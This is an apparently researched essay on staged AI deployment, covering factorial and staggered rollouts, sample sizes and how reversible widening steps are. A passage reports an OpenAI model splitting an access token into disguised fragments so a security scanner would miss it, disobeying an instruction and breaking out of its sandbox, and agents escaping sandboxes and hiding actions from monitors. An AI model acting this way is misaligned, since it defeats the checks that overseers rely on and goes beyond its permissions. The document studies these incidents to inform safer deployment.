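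The April instruction was released alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing Claude Code before and after 16 April would have mixed their effects. Anthropic separated them by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. In one test, quality dropped 3% on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, so the new model alone couldn't explain the drop. According to Anthropic, the instruction reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

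Anthropic could run this experiment because it can remove one line of a prompt and repeat the same coding tasks. A developer that has opened its product to the public in a new country can't repeat the launch with different customers, so it could have much more trouble separating the effect of public access from the effect of the new country.

InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Her findings fit the three causes Anthropic identified, but session files alone don't show what Anthropic changed or when. A dated record of every change is therefore useful evidence, even though it can't separate the effects of two changes made on the same day.

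### What a clean stage adds to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case whose scope includes the model, who can access it, and an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. A deployment stage without incidents is evidence that this combination is safe as a whole, so the safety argument may no longer hold if the developer changes one part.

Suppose the energy supplier makes all three changes again but holds every refund for two days, and the rate stays at 10. This is good evidence for a public service in two countries that combines unattended refunds with the two-day hold. It doesn't show that the hold is unnecessary, or that unattended refunds would be safe in a product with other features. Buhl and colleagues start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A new combination therefore needs its own argument,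 even if every part of it has already been in a clean stage.

A good result for a wide envelope doesn't guarantee a good result for a narrower one either. Closing a service to some users will usually reduce the total number of incidents, but it can raise the rate. In the example where the overall rate fell to 6.5, removing the new users would leave only the old group, whose rate is 20. If the supplier's limit were 10, the narrower service would fail even though the wider one passed.

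In its guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a manufacturer compare the device with each change alone to the unmodified device, discuss how one change affects another, and describe the cumulative effect of all the changes. For the energy supplier, the separate comparisons would give 15, 12 and 10, and the full combination would give 62. The gap between 62 and the predicted 17 would reveal an interaction. The supplier would need further tests or a convincing explanation of how the fraud works to find out which changes interact.

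The FDA also wants manufacturers to test a modified device against both the original and the most recent version. If five updates each raise the incident rate by 10%, each looks tolerable compared with the previous version, but the final rate is 61% higher than the original. The guidance recommends planning only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, notes that the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and that such documents aren't legally enforceable. A developer of a general assistant would find these comparisons harder than most device makers do, because its product has many more uses.

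Bundling changes can still be reasonable. If the supplier wants only the complete package, tests it on a small scale and is willing to withdraw all of it when something goes wrong, it may not need to know what each part contributes. Some changes belong together, such as a new country and its language. But if the supplier wants to keep the second country after a bad launch, or offer unattended refunds elsewhere after a good one, it needs separate evidence about that part, which a single bundled launch can't provide.

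## Rollout designs that keep the effects apart

To get separate evidence about each change, a developer has to avoid always introducing the changes together. The energy supplier wants to open its assistant to the public (A), pay refunds without a clerk's approval (B) and launch in a second country (C). The table repeats the invented incident rates for all eight combinations and shows which combinations the supplier would observe under each of three rollout designs.

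| Changes in force | Incidents per million sessions | One at a time | Half design | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| A | 15 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| B | 12 | | ✓ | |
| C | 10 | | ✓ | |
| A and B | 62 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| A and C | 15 | | | ✓ |
| B and C | 12 | | | ✓ |
| A, B and C | 62 | ✓ | ✓ | |

### One factor at a time

Flight-test crews traditionally change one factor at a time and check the result before changing another. In *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, Hashii and Thompson describe how the US Air Force and NASA handle the riskiest test flights. The crew rehearses in a simulator, and engineers on the ground watch the data during the flight, sometimes using it to predict how the aircraft will behave at the next test point. Hashii and Thompson also suggest planned pauses, for example after testing to 80% of the design load and before going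 to 100%. An AI developer can use such a pause as an evidence gate, where the next step depends on the results of the last stage.

If the supplier returns to the old service before each test, it will never try public access and unattended refunds together, so it will miss their interaction. If it keeps each change that passes, it will observe the interaction, but the service it ends up with will depend on the order in which it tests the changes.

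Under the earlier limit of 20 incidents per million sessions, a supplier that opens to the public first and then removes the clerk sees the rate jump to 62. It brings the clerk back, moves on to the second country and ends with a public service at 15 incidents per million. If it removes the clerk first and then opens to the public, it responds to the jump by closing public access, and ends with a staff-only service at 12. Both services meet the limit, but the public one is probably worth far more, and a supplier that removed the clerk first would never find it.

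One-at-a-time testing also compares each stage with an earlier period, so anything else that happened in between gets mixed into the result.

### What flight testers have tried instead

In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of settings in advance so that they can estimate several effects from the same data. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a trial at Edwards Air Force Base in California by the 418th Flight Test Squadron, which officials called the first unit to "fully employ" the method. The magazine suggested that the trial's real purpose was to try out the method. The squadron was studying oscillations in the C-17 transport aircraft, which can build up when a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. Three pilots flew three manoeuvres with two flap settings and either the old or the new flight control software, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2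 = 36 possible combinations. The pilots did not know which software was running. The method suits this problem because the software may work well with one pilot's habits and badly with another's.

In *Application of Design of Experiments to Flight Test*, Tucker, Hutto and Dagli used a real flight-test program to compare five ways of choosing test points, including the classic method of having experts pick them. The designed experiments generally needed 50 to 80% fewer resources, such as flight hours, to reach a similar understanding of the aircraft. This is one case study, and such savings depend on results varying fairly smoothly between test points. An aircraft's drag usually varies smoothly, but fraud may jump as soon as a trick becomes profitable.

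A design's predictions are therefore worth checking. *Design of Experiments Development for Rotorcraft Acoustic Flight Testing* (2025) describes helicopter noise tests in which the US Army and NASA used three experimental designs alongside the one-at-a-time approach and planned extra test points to see how well the designs worked. The energy supplier could similarly predict the rate for one combination from the rates for the others before trying it.

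Crews proceed gradually only partly for efficiency. A design that combines the highest speed with the tightest turn may be informative, but the crew still has to approach that point in small steps.

### Factorial rollout: all eight combinations

In a full factorial rollout, the supplier runs all eight combinations at the same time, with equal traffic in each. It calculates the main effect of public access by comparing the four groups that have it with the four that don't:

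(15 + 15 + 62 + 62)/4 − (10 + 10 + 12 + 12)/4 = 27.5

It can make the same comparison for the other two changes using the same sessions. If it instead ran one group on the old service and one group with each change alone, each comparison would use only half the traffic.

The supplier can also use the eight groups to measure the interaction of 45 between public access and unattended refunds, which is the same in both countries. The supplier now knows that it can launch in the second country and should keep the clerk for public users.

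The supplier can randomly choose which refunds go to a clerk, but it can't randomly assign whether a user is a customer or a member of staff, or which country a household is in. The 5 extra incidents with public access therefore reflect who the public users are as well as what access lets them do. The supplier can still randomize the refund procedure within each user group and country, which is enough to show in which of them sending refunds to a clerk makes a difference.

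Six changes would need 64 groups, and a service with 200,000 conversations a week could give each group only about 3,000.

Software companies often run something like a factorial design without planning one. Zhao and colleagues give each feature its own rollout, so that engineers can trace a fault to it, and allow several rollouts to run in parallel. If the random splits are independent, some users will get two new features at once. But when each feature is at the 1% stage of its ramp-up, only 1 user in 10,000 gets both, or about 20 conversations a week out of 200,000. Two 1% stages without faults therefore provide almost no evidence about the combination, which a quarter of users will get when each feature reaches 50%.

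### Half a factorial, and a harmless change that looks dangerous

A fractional factorial design saves traffic by leaving out some combinations. For three changes, the usual half design tests four of the eight combinations: public access alone, unattended refunds alone, the second country alone, and all three together. Their rates are 15, 12, 10 and 62, respectively.

To estimate the effect of the second country, the supplier compares the two groups that have it with the two that don't:

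(10 + 62)/2 − (15 + 12)/2 = 22.5

The second country is harmless, yet it appears to add 22.5 incidents per million sessions. In these four groups, the second country is present exactly when public access and unattended refunds are both absent or both present, so the calculation can't separate the country's effect from the interaction between the other two changes. The estimate is half of the 45 because only one of the two groups in the second country has both changes.

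The same calculation gives 27.5 for public access and 24.5 for unattended refunds. Both are correct, but only because the second country doesn't interact with either, and the supplier can't tell that from these four groups.

Running the other four combinations would resolve the confusion. There the second country appears to *prevent* 22.5 incidents:

(15 + 12)/2 − (10 + 62)/2 = −22.5

The two results average to zero, which is the country's true main effect. But to get both results, the supplier has to run all eight combinations, so it saves no runs.

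Half designs work better with more changes. With six changes, testing a well-chosen half of the 64 combinations is enough to separate the effects of every single change and every pair. A pair's effect can be confused only with the joint effect of the other four changes. A half design for three changes is reasonable when interactions are unlikely, as with the wording of three help pages, but it's a poor choice when two of the changes together could let a stranger take money.

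### Staggered rollouts and holdbacks

In a staggered rollout, a developer introduces a change in some regions or customer plans first and keeps others on the old conditions as a comparison group, called a holdback.

Suppose the assistant is already public, with a clerk, and has 15 incidents per million sessions everywhere. The supplier removes the clerk in Dublin and keeps Cork as a holdback. A fraud gang then discovers the service and adds 8 incidents per million sessions in both cities. Dublin's rate rises to 70 and Cork's to 23. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the holdback from the change in Dublin:

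(70 − 15) − (23 − 15) = 47

This is correct if the two cities would have changed by the same amount had the clerk stayed in both. If the gang had attacked only Dublin, the calculation would have given 55 as the effect of removing the clerk. The supplier can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months, but that won't rule out a new gang attacking only one city. Using many regions, and choosing at random which go first, makes such coincidences less likely to distort the result.

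Developers often don't choose at random which users get a change first. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for some Claude Code plans before others, and companies on an Enterprise plan differ from individual subscribers in ways that affect risk.

Three groups can cover all eight combinations if they adopt the changes in different orders. Suppose staff initially use the assistant for customers on fixed, variable and prepaid tariffs. The supplier could introduce the changes like this:

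| Stage | Fixed tariff | Variable tariff | Prepaid tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None (10) | None (10) | None (10) |
| 1 | A (15) | B (12) | C (10) |
| 2 | A and B (62) | B and C (12) | A and C (15) |
| 3 | All three (62) | All three (62) | All three (62) |

Each tariff gets only one new change per stage. After stage 2, the supplier can see that something is wrong on the fixed tariff and cancel stage 3 before the problem spreads. But the supplier tries each pair of changes on only one tariff, so a peculiarity of fixed-tariff customers could look like an interaction between the changes. A small holdback within each tariff would show what would have happened to those customers without the latest change.

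Zhao and colleagues make the holdback the same size as the group that gets the feature, to avoid a statistical problem called Simpson's paradox. Suppose weekdays and the weekend each have a million sessions, with 10 incidents on weekdays and 20 at the weekend. A harmless feature reaches 10% of users on weekdays and 50% at the weekend. Its users have 11 incidents in 600,000 sessions, or about 18 per million, while everyone else has 19 in 1.4 million, or about 14 per million. The feature looks worse only because a larger share of its sessions fell at the weekend. A holdback of equal size on each day would also have a rate of about 18 per million.

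A phased release like those Mao and Bojinov describe at LinkedIn is a staggered design in which people who receive a change keep it in the next stage. Most LinkedIn experiments finish both main stages within a week. That may be long enough to measure clicks, but it gives attackers little time to find a weakness.

### Switching a change off again

A developer can also test a suspected cause by removing it. If the rate rises from 15 to 62 when the clerk leaves and falls back to 15 when she returns, coincidence is a much less likely explanation, because an unrelated cause would have had to start and stop at the same times.

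The supplier should bring the clerk back for a random half of refunds rather than all of them. Developers tend to reverse a change after an unusually bad week, and the following week would probably be better even without the reversal. Leaving half of the refunds unattended lets the supplier compare refunds handled with and without the clerk over the same period.

This test works only if the effect ends when the change is reversed. A fraud gang that learned about the assistant while refunds were unattended may keep attacking after the clerk returns, so the rate might fall only to 25. The supplier could then wrongly conclude that the clerk's absence caused only part of the increase.

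### How many sessions it takes

Serious incidents are so rare that even a well-designed comparison can take years. To tell two incident rates apart, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

sessions, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an incident per session. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 15 and 10 per million, n is about 8 million. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it needs four groups instead of two, and each has to be larger.

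| What the supplier wants to detect | Groups | Sessions per group | Weeks at 200,000 sessions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate of 62 instead of 10 | 2 | 210,000 | 2 |
| A rate of 15 instead of 10 | 2 | 7.8 million | 78 |
| A rate of 12 instead of 10 | 2 | 43 million | 432 |
| An interaction of 45 | 4 | 380,000 | 8 |
| An interaction of 5 | 4 | 18.5 million | 370 |

Detecting an interaction of 5 takes nearly five times as much traffic as detecting a simple effect of the same size. The large interaction in the example takes only eight weeks to detect, but about 24 incidents would occur in that time among public users without a clerk. The supplier might accept that if each incident were a misdirected refund, but nobody should test whether two features are dangerous together this way if each incident would be a death.

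### Near misses, hired attackers and simulators

The supplier can use fewer sessions by counting near misses, such as wrong refunds that the clerk stops. If near misses are 100 times as common as incidents and rise in the same proportion, the supplier could detect a 50% increase with about 78,000 sessions per group instead of 7.8 million.

The supplier can also use near misses to get an early estimate of the incident rate for a combination it hasn't launched. While the clerk is still in place in the public service, the supplier can count the refunds she rejects. If she stops 30 incidents per million sessions, removing her should raise the rate from 15 to at least 45. The true rate would be 62, because some fraudsters will try only after they hear that nobody is checking.

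Testers who play the attackers, a practice called red-teaming, can look for those missing 17. The supplier can remove the clerk, give the testers fake accounts and fake money, and ask them to steal as much as they can. This may reveal how the fraud works before a customer loses anything, but it doesn't show how often real criminals would attempt it.

A simulator can run thousands of artificial customers through every combination, including ones too dangerous to offer to the public. Its results depend on what its designers included. Hashii and Thompson value simulators highly for rehearsing difficult manoeuvres, but say that these simulations have traditionally lacked realistic structural responses from the airframe. A simulated population of honest customers would have a similar gap, because it would never produce the fraud that makes public access and unattended refunds dangerous together.

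If these tests go well, the supplier can still introduce the dangerous combination gradually, for example by limiting unattended refunds for the public to €5 at first. The limit reduces the harm from each failure, but it may also deter the criminals the supplier needs to learn about.

### When groups affect one another

Like Li and colleagues' release algorithm, all these comparisons assume that the groups don't affect each other. If unattended refunds free the clerk to spend more time on the group she still checks, she catches more errors there, and the gap between the groups exaggerates the harm of removing her from every group.

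The supplier can reduce interference by assigning whole towns, each with its own clerk, instead of individual customers. But sessions in one town, like those of one user, aren't independent. With m sessions per town and a correlation of ρ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each town had 1,000 sessions, even a correlation of 0.001 would nearly double the required sample.

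Attackers also choose where to attack, even when accounts are assigned at random. A fraudster who meets a clerk can open new accounts until one lands in the unattended group, which would make that group's fraud rate higher than it would be after a full release. If the unattended group is very small, fraudsters may ignore it, and its rate will be too low.

Some combinations are also wrong to assign to anyone. A developer can't randomly give suicidal teenagers a chatbot without crisis protections to measure how much the protections help. It can instead compare two versions that clinicians consider acceptable, or study the unsafe one with simulated users. If the combination remains untested, the developer has no basis for assuming the separate effects add up and should keep the combination outside the envelope.

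### Planned changes to medical devices

The FDA (2024) asks for the combined effect of planned changes as part of a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications to an AI-enabled device before making them. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting the device for review each time. The plan has three parts:

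- a description of each modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

Where applicable, the protocol should include tests of the whole device, both after each modification and for the planned modifications "in aggregate". If a modification fails because of the plan itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the modification out. The FDA wants the assessment to show that the combined modifications are unlikely to create risks the manufacturer hasn't dealt with.

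For three changes, these comparisons cover the same four groups as the half design, plus the original device. They can therefore reveal an interaction without showing which pair of changes is responsible.

The plans also cover a limited range of changes. They can include retraining a model, accepting images from a new scanner, or authorizing a device for a specific subgroup of the patients it already serves. But the device has to keep its intended use, and the FDA believes that most changes to a device's purpose or patient population are hard to judge in advance. Opening a product to a new population would therefore usually need a new review. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stresses that the plans are optional, so a company can still seek review of each significant change as it arises.

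### The case for launching everything together

The main argument for a bundled launch is speed. Testing three changes one at a time, at 78 weeks each, would take four and a half years. Customers would have to wait for a useful product, and the supplier might change the model several times before the tests finished.

Real use is also always mixed, so separate results may not help a supplier that wants only the complete package. The intermediate combinations can cause problems too. During a factorial rollout, support staff have to remember which of eight versions a caller is using. Some combinations make little sense, such as opening in Germany before anyone on the support team can read German.

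These are good reasons to leave out pointless combinations, but a factorial rollout doesn't have to be slow. It tests all three changes at once, and if their effects are additive, it can estimate all of them with about as much traffic as one change would need alone. The supplier can also build a separate switch for each change, launch the bundle to a small random group with a holdback, and switch parts off if the rate rises.

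A small bundled launch may not show the rise, however. At 1% of traffic, the assistant would handle 2,000 conversations a week, and a rate of 62 per million would produce one incident about every eight weeks. It would take two years to reach the 210,000 conversations needed to distinguish that rate from 10 per million. The supplier would have to rely on near misses and red-teaming here as well, or expose many more people to the worst combination.

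The supplier can't test every change separately, so it should prioritize separating those that could together make serious harm possible. Here, it should introduce public access and unattended refunds in separate steps. It can probably launch in the second country alongside either step, as long as the same refund checks apply there and support staff can understand the customers.

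## Which widening steps can be undone

Suppose the energy supplier removes the clerk, sees the incident rate jump and brings her back. The setting is the same as before, but fraudsters still have the money, and customers who had got used to instant refunds now have to wait. Whether the supplier has undone the change depends on four questions:

1. Can the developer switch the setting back?
2. How fast can it do that?
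3. Can anyone repair the harm already done?
4. Will users and partners accept the return?

Rolling back a widening step can leave behind harm, data, dependence or copies, which are called the step's residue. It's easy to overlook this residue and call a step reversible just because it can be rolled back.

Speed includes the time it takes to notice the problem. At 200,000 conversations a week, removing the clerk raised the supplier's weekly loss from €10,000 to €30,000. If the supplier takes three weeks to notice and a day to bring her back, the change costs

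€20,000 × (21 + 1)/7 ≈ €63,000

An instant switch would save only about €3,000 of that, while noticing a week sooner would save €20,000.

### Eight steps and four questions

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It lists five ways to narrow a deployment: restrict who can use the model, limit how often they can use it, remove capabilities or features, prohibit some uses, or shut the model down. Most of these reverse a widening step. For example, a cap on prompts per hour reverses growth in traffic.

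In one hypothetical scenario, a developer lets users send more prompts per hour, which makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods. A political group then uses such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The developer brings back the old cap but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. A full shutdown would also have stopped the campaign, but it would have done much more harm to everyone else.

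The table applies the four questions to eight common steps. The times are rough, and a documented case usually supports only part of its row.

| Step | Can the setting go back? | How fast? | Can anyone repair the harm? | Will people accept it? | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share of traffic | Yes | Minutes to a day | Depends on the failure | Usually | ChatGPT's sycophantic update, 2025 |
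| New country | Yes, if the developer can tell where users are | Hours to days | Depends on the failure | Reluctantly | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
| New user group | Only for users the developer can identify | Days to weeks | Partly | Often not | Character.AI and minors, 2025 |
| New tool | Yes | Minutes to days | Not if data has left | Depends on how much work relies on it | Drift's access to Salesforce, 2025 |
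| Memory | Partly | Minutes to stop, longer to clean up | Partly | Mixed | Reasoning only |
| Unattended action | Yes, if people can take over again | Minutes to months | Often not | Mixed | Driverless taxis in San Francisco, 2023 |
| API access | Yes, but a customer may return by another route | Days to months | Mostly out of the developer's reach | Often not | FoloToy, 2025; Cursor, 2026 |
| Released weights | No | Never | Rarely | Nobody has to | Reasoning only |

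Traffic share is the easiest dimension to reverse while the old version is still running, because the developer only has to change a percentage and few people depend on a version they have had for less than a week. Even the full rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about a day.

Withdrawing from a country is almost as easy if the developer can block users there. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's block on users in Italy as an example. A developer that can't enforce a boundary may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or may miss some of the people it means to exclude, as Character.AI reportedly did with minors.

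A developer can disable a tool in minutes if it has its own switch, but that won't recall an email already sent or records that someone has copied, as in the Drift theft.

Restoring human approval is quick only if the staff who gave it are still there. The energy supplier can change the setting in a minute, but if it has let 99 of its 100 clerks go, refunds will pile up while it hires and trains new staff.

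A contract with a notice period can slow the closing of an API, as with Cursor.

### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

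OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but couldn't get enough of its customers to accept the removal. The case is good evidence about the fourth question, even though OpenAI had swapped one model for another rather than narrowed an envelope.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some users as attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style. That style, which worried OpenAI in the sycophantic update of April 2025, may also have made GPT-4o hard to withdraw. Users' protests show how much they want a model back, but are weak evidence that it was good for them.

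On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then it had given the newer models more personality and let users adjust their warmth. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people relied on the model, because most users weren't paying subscribers and couldn't choose it. If 5% of users were subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

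The second time, OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on schedule but still offered it through the API. It had given 15 days' notice and designed a replacement to address the complaints, both of which probably helped it keep to the date. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organizations can also turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt.

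O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that dependence on a model would make developers less willing to withdraw it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many people to build anything on it, whereas GPT-4o had been available for about 15 months.

A longer rollout stage gives better evidence about rare failures, but it also gives users more time to become dependent on the feature being tested. A developer can reduce this conflict by telling early users that the feature is temporary and by not letting them build essential work on it until the evidence is judged good enough to proceed.

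### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, widened its San Francisco service along several dimensions. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Previously it could charge only at night and in part of the city. It had a permit for 300 driverless cars there, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles halved that number the same month after one of them hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

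Halving the fleet reduces n in the expression for expected harm but doesn't change p or s, so each remaining trip is as dangerous as before.

On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the company could still run its cars with a safety driver. The order therefore reversed the step in autonomy without banning the cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

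The DMV's order took effect immediately, but it came 22 days after the crash. KQED reported that one of the DMV's reasons was that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found that two of the company's reports to it left out what happened after the impact. A regulator can't respond to harm it doesn't know about, so a company that withholds information slows the rollback.

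Cruise settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million, according to NZ Herald. The money may pay for her care but doesn't undo her injuries.

Cruise's driverless service never recovered from its suspension. GM executives said for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back, then announced in December 2024 that GM would stop funding them (Mathews 2024). The suspension may not have been GM's only reason, but the case shows that a developer can narrow its envelope and never manage to widen it again. A company that expects this has a motive to play down incidents, which slows the next rollback.

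### OpenAI restores an internal model with more monitoring

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model got around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, so the company suspended access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents.

In one case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole token. Each step could look harmless to software that checked one action at a time.

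In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its method.

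OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The information that spread was a useful training technique, but closing the entry would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a password or a patient's records.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

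This is encouraging, but OpenAI did the checking itself, and the replays didn't reproduce the original situations exactly. The rollback was also unusually easy because the only users were OpenAI's own staff.

### Training resumes without internet access

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks and followed an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. When training resumed, new security controls increased the computing needed for some parts of it by an average of 20%, Fortune (2026) reported.

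The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

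OpenAI resumed the activity without restoring internet access, a permission that had made it dangerous. The energy supplier could similarly reopen its assistant to the public while keeping the clerk in place.

The fixes need outside confirmation. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified this. The restart also concerned training and internal use, so it is little evidence of whether customers would accept a product that came back with fewer permissions.

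### What stays behind after the switch

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can close that person's account at once. But if the person has already circulated the design, containment has failed, though changing the model can still prevent another such design.

Wrong payments are easier to correct. The supplier's assistant makes about 1,000 wrong refunds a week at full traffic. If the supplier holds every refund for two days before paying it, about 286 of the wrong ones will still be on hold when it discovers the fault, and it can cancel those it can identify. For the rest, it has to ask people to return the money, and some will refuse or will already have spent it.

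Changes to memory are hard to undo because restoring an old version of the software doesn't restore the old data. If a faulty update stores false tariffs for a week before the supplier withdraws it, the earlier version of the assistant will still read those false entries. The supplier could restore last week's copy of the whole memory, but that would also erase any true entries added since. If it has a record of each entry's origin, it can delete or recheck only the suspect ones.

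A data leak is even harder to undo. The supplier can stop the leak and replace any stolen passwords so the old ones no longer work, but it can't make a customer's leaked medical history private again.

### Released weights are the limiting case

A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the files from its website and stop supporting the model, but it can't cut off access for people who run copies on their own machines. It also can't force anyone to install a corrected version, and users can retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

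Suppose 10,000 people download a model and the developer persuades 99% of them to delete it. The other 100 copies still work, and their owners can make more. People who plan to misuse the model are also the least likely to delete it.

Sam Altman wrote that one reason for delaying OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025 was that the company would be unable to take it back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for such models.

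A rough calculation shows how much reversibility can be worth. Suppose a step has a 5% chance of causing €20,000 of extra harm a week. If the developer can end the harm after four weeks, the expected cost is

0.05 × €20,000 × 4 = €4,000

If the harm continues for five years, the expected cost is €260,000. The probability of failure is the same in both cases, but the irreversible step needs 65 times as much benefit to justify it.

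Irreversibility also has an advantage for users, who can keep an open-weight model they rely on after the developer loses interest in it. Subscribers who preferred GPT-4o could not do this. Permanence may well be a net benefit when a model is weak and has little potential for harm. If the model is dangerous, it makes sense to release the weights last, after a period of API access. Even then, the API period only tests the model with the developer's filters and account checks in place, and releasing the weights removes both.

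### What a prepared rollback needs

A developer needs an off switch that works during an emergency. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a monitoring service that overloaded the servers it uses to manage its other systems. The company noticed the problem a few minutes before customers did, but couldn't repair it quickly because its engineers needed the servers that had stopped responding (Webtekno's *OpenAI Tarihindeki En Büyük Kesintinin Nedenini Açıkladı*). ChatGPT and the API went down in one of the company's longest outages. A developer should therefore make sure that its off switch doesn't depend on the main system, and test the switch while that system is failing.

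Customers then need something to fall back on. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a fallback in advance with customers in safety-critical work. It could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. An older model isn't always safe, since it may have the same fault. In one of their scenarios, a company finds that its model has been secretly taking other users' computing power, and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it has tested them too. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit AI's involvement from the start than to rely on a fallback.

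O'Brien and colleagues recommend notifying safety-critical customers first. A developer can announce a retirement weeks ahead, but in an emergency it may have to shut the model down before telling customers. A developer that has promised in its contracts to keep its service running 99.9% of the time may also feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest exempting emergencies from such promises.

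Finally, someone must have the authority to act. In the same scenario, the security team confirms the danger at 5 a.m., while the chief executive and head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down because the response plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also describe Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production.

Sharing authority this widely causes more false alarms. If 50 employees can each shut down a service, and each does so by mistake once every ten years, the service will stop needlessly five times a year. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. The energy supplier could let any support worker suspend unattended refunds but require a manager to shut down the whole assistant. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024)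 adds that such measures depend on continuous logging and monitoring, because otherwise nobody would know when a threshold had been reached.

### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer that is able to roll back a deployment may still hesitate, because a shutdown can send its customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to support the decision to roll back.

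California's rules for automated vehicles already let the DMV suspend permits such as Cruise's immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, and the suspension has no set end date, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks them will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

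The DMV could act easily because Cruise needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road. A developer generally needs no permit to offer a chatbot, so a government that wants one withdrawn quickly needs another legal basis, as the US Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

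## Which axes change risk most

Suppose a developer plans several widening steps and can afford to test only one of them thoroughly. It should presumably test the one that changes risk most, but "most" could mean any of these:

- The step adds the most expected harm.
- It makes the worst case worse.
- It makes a new kind of harm possible.
- It costs the developer the most knowledge or control.

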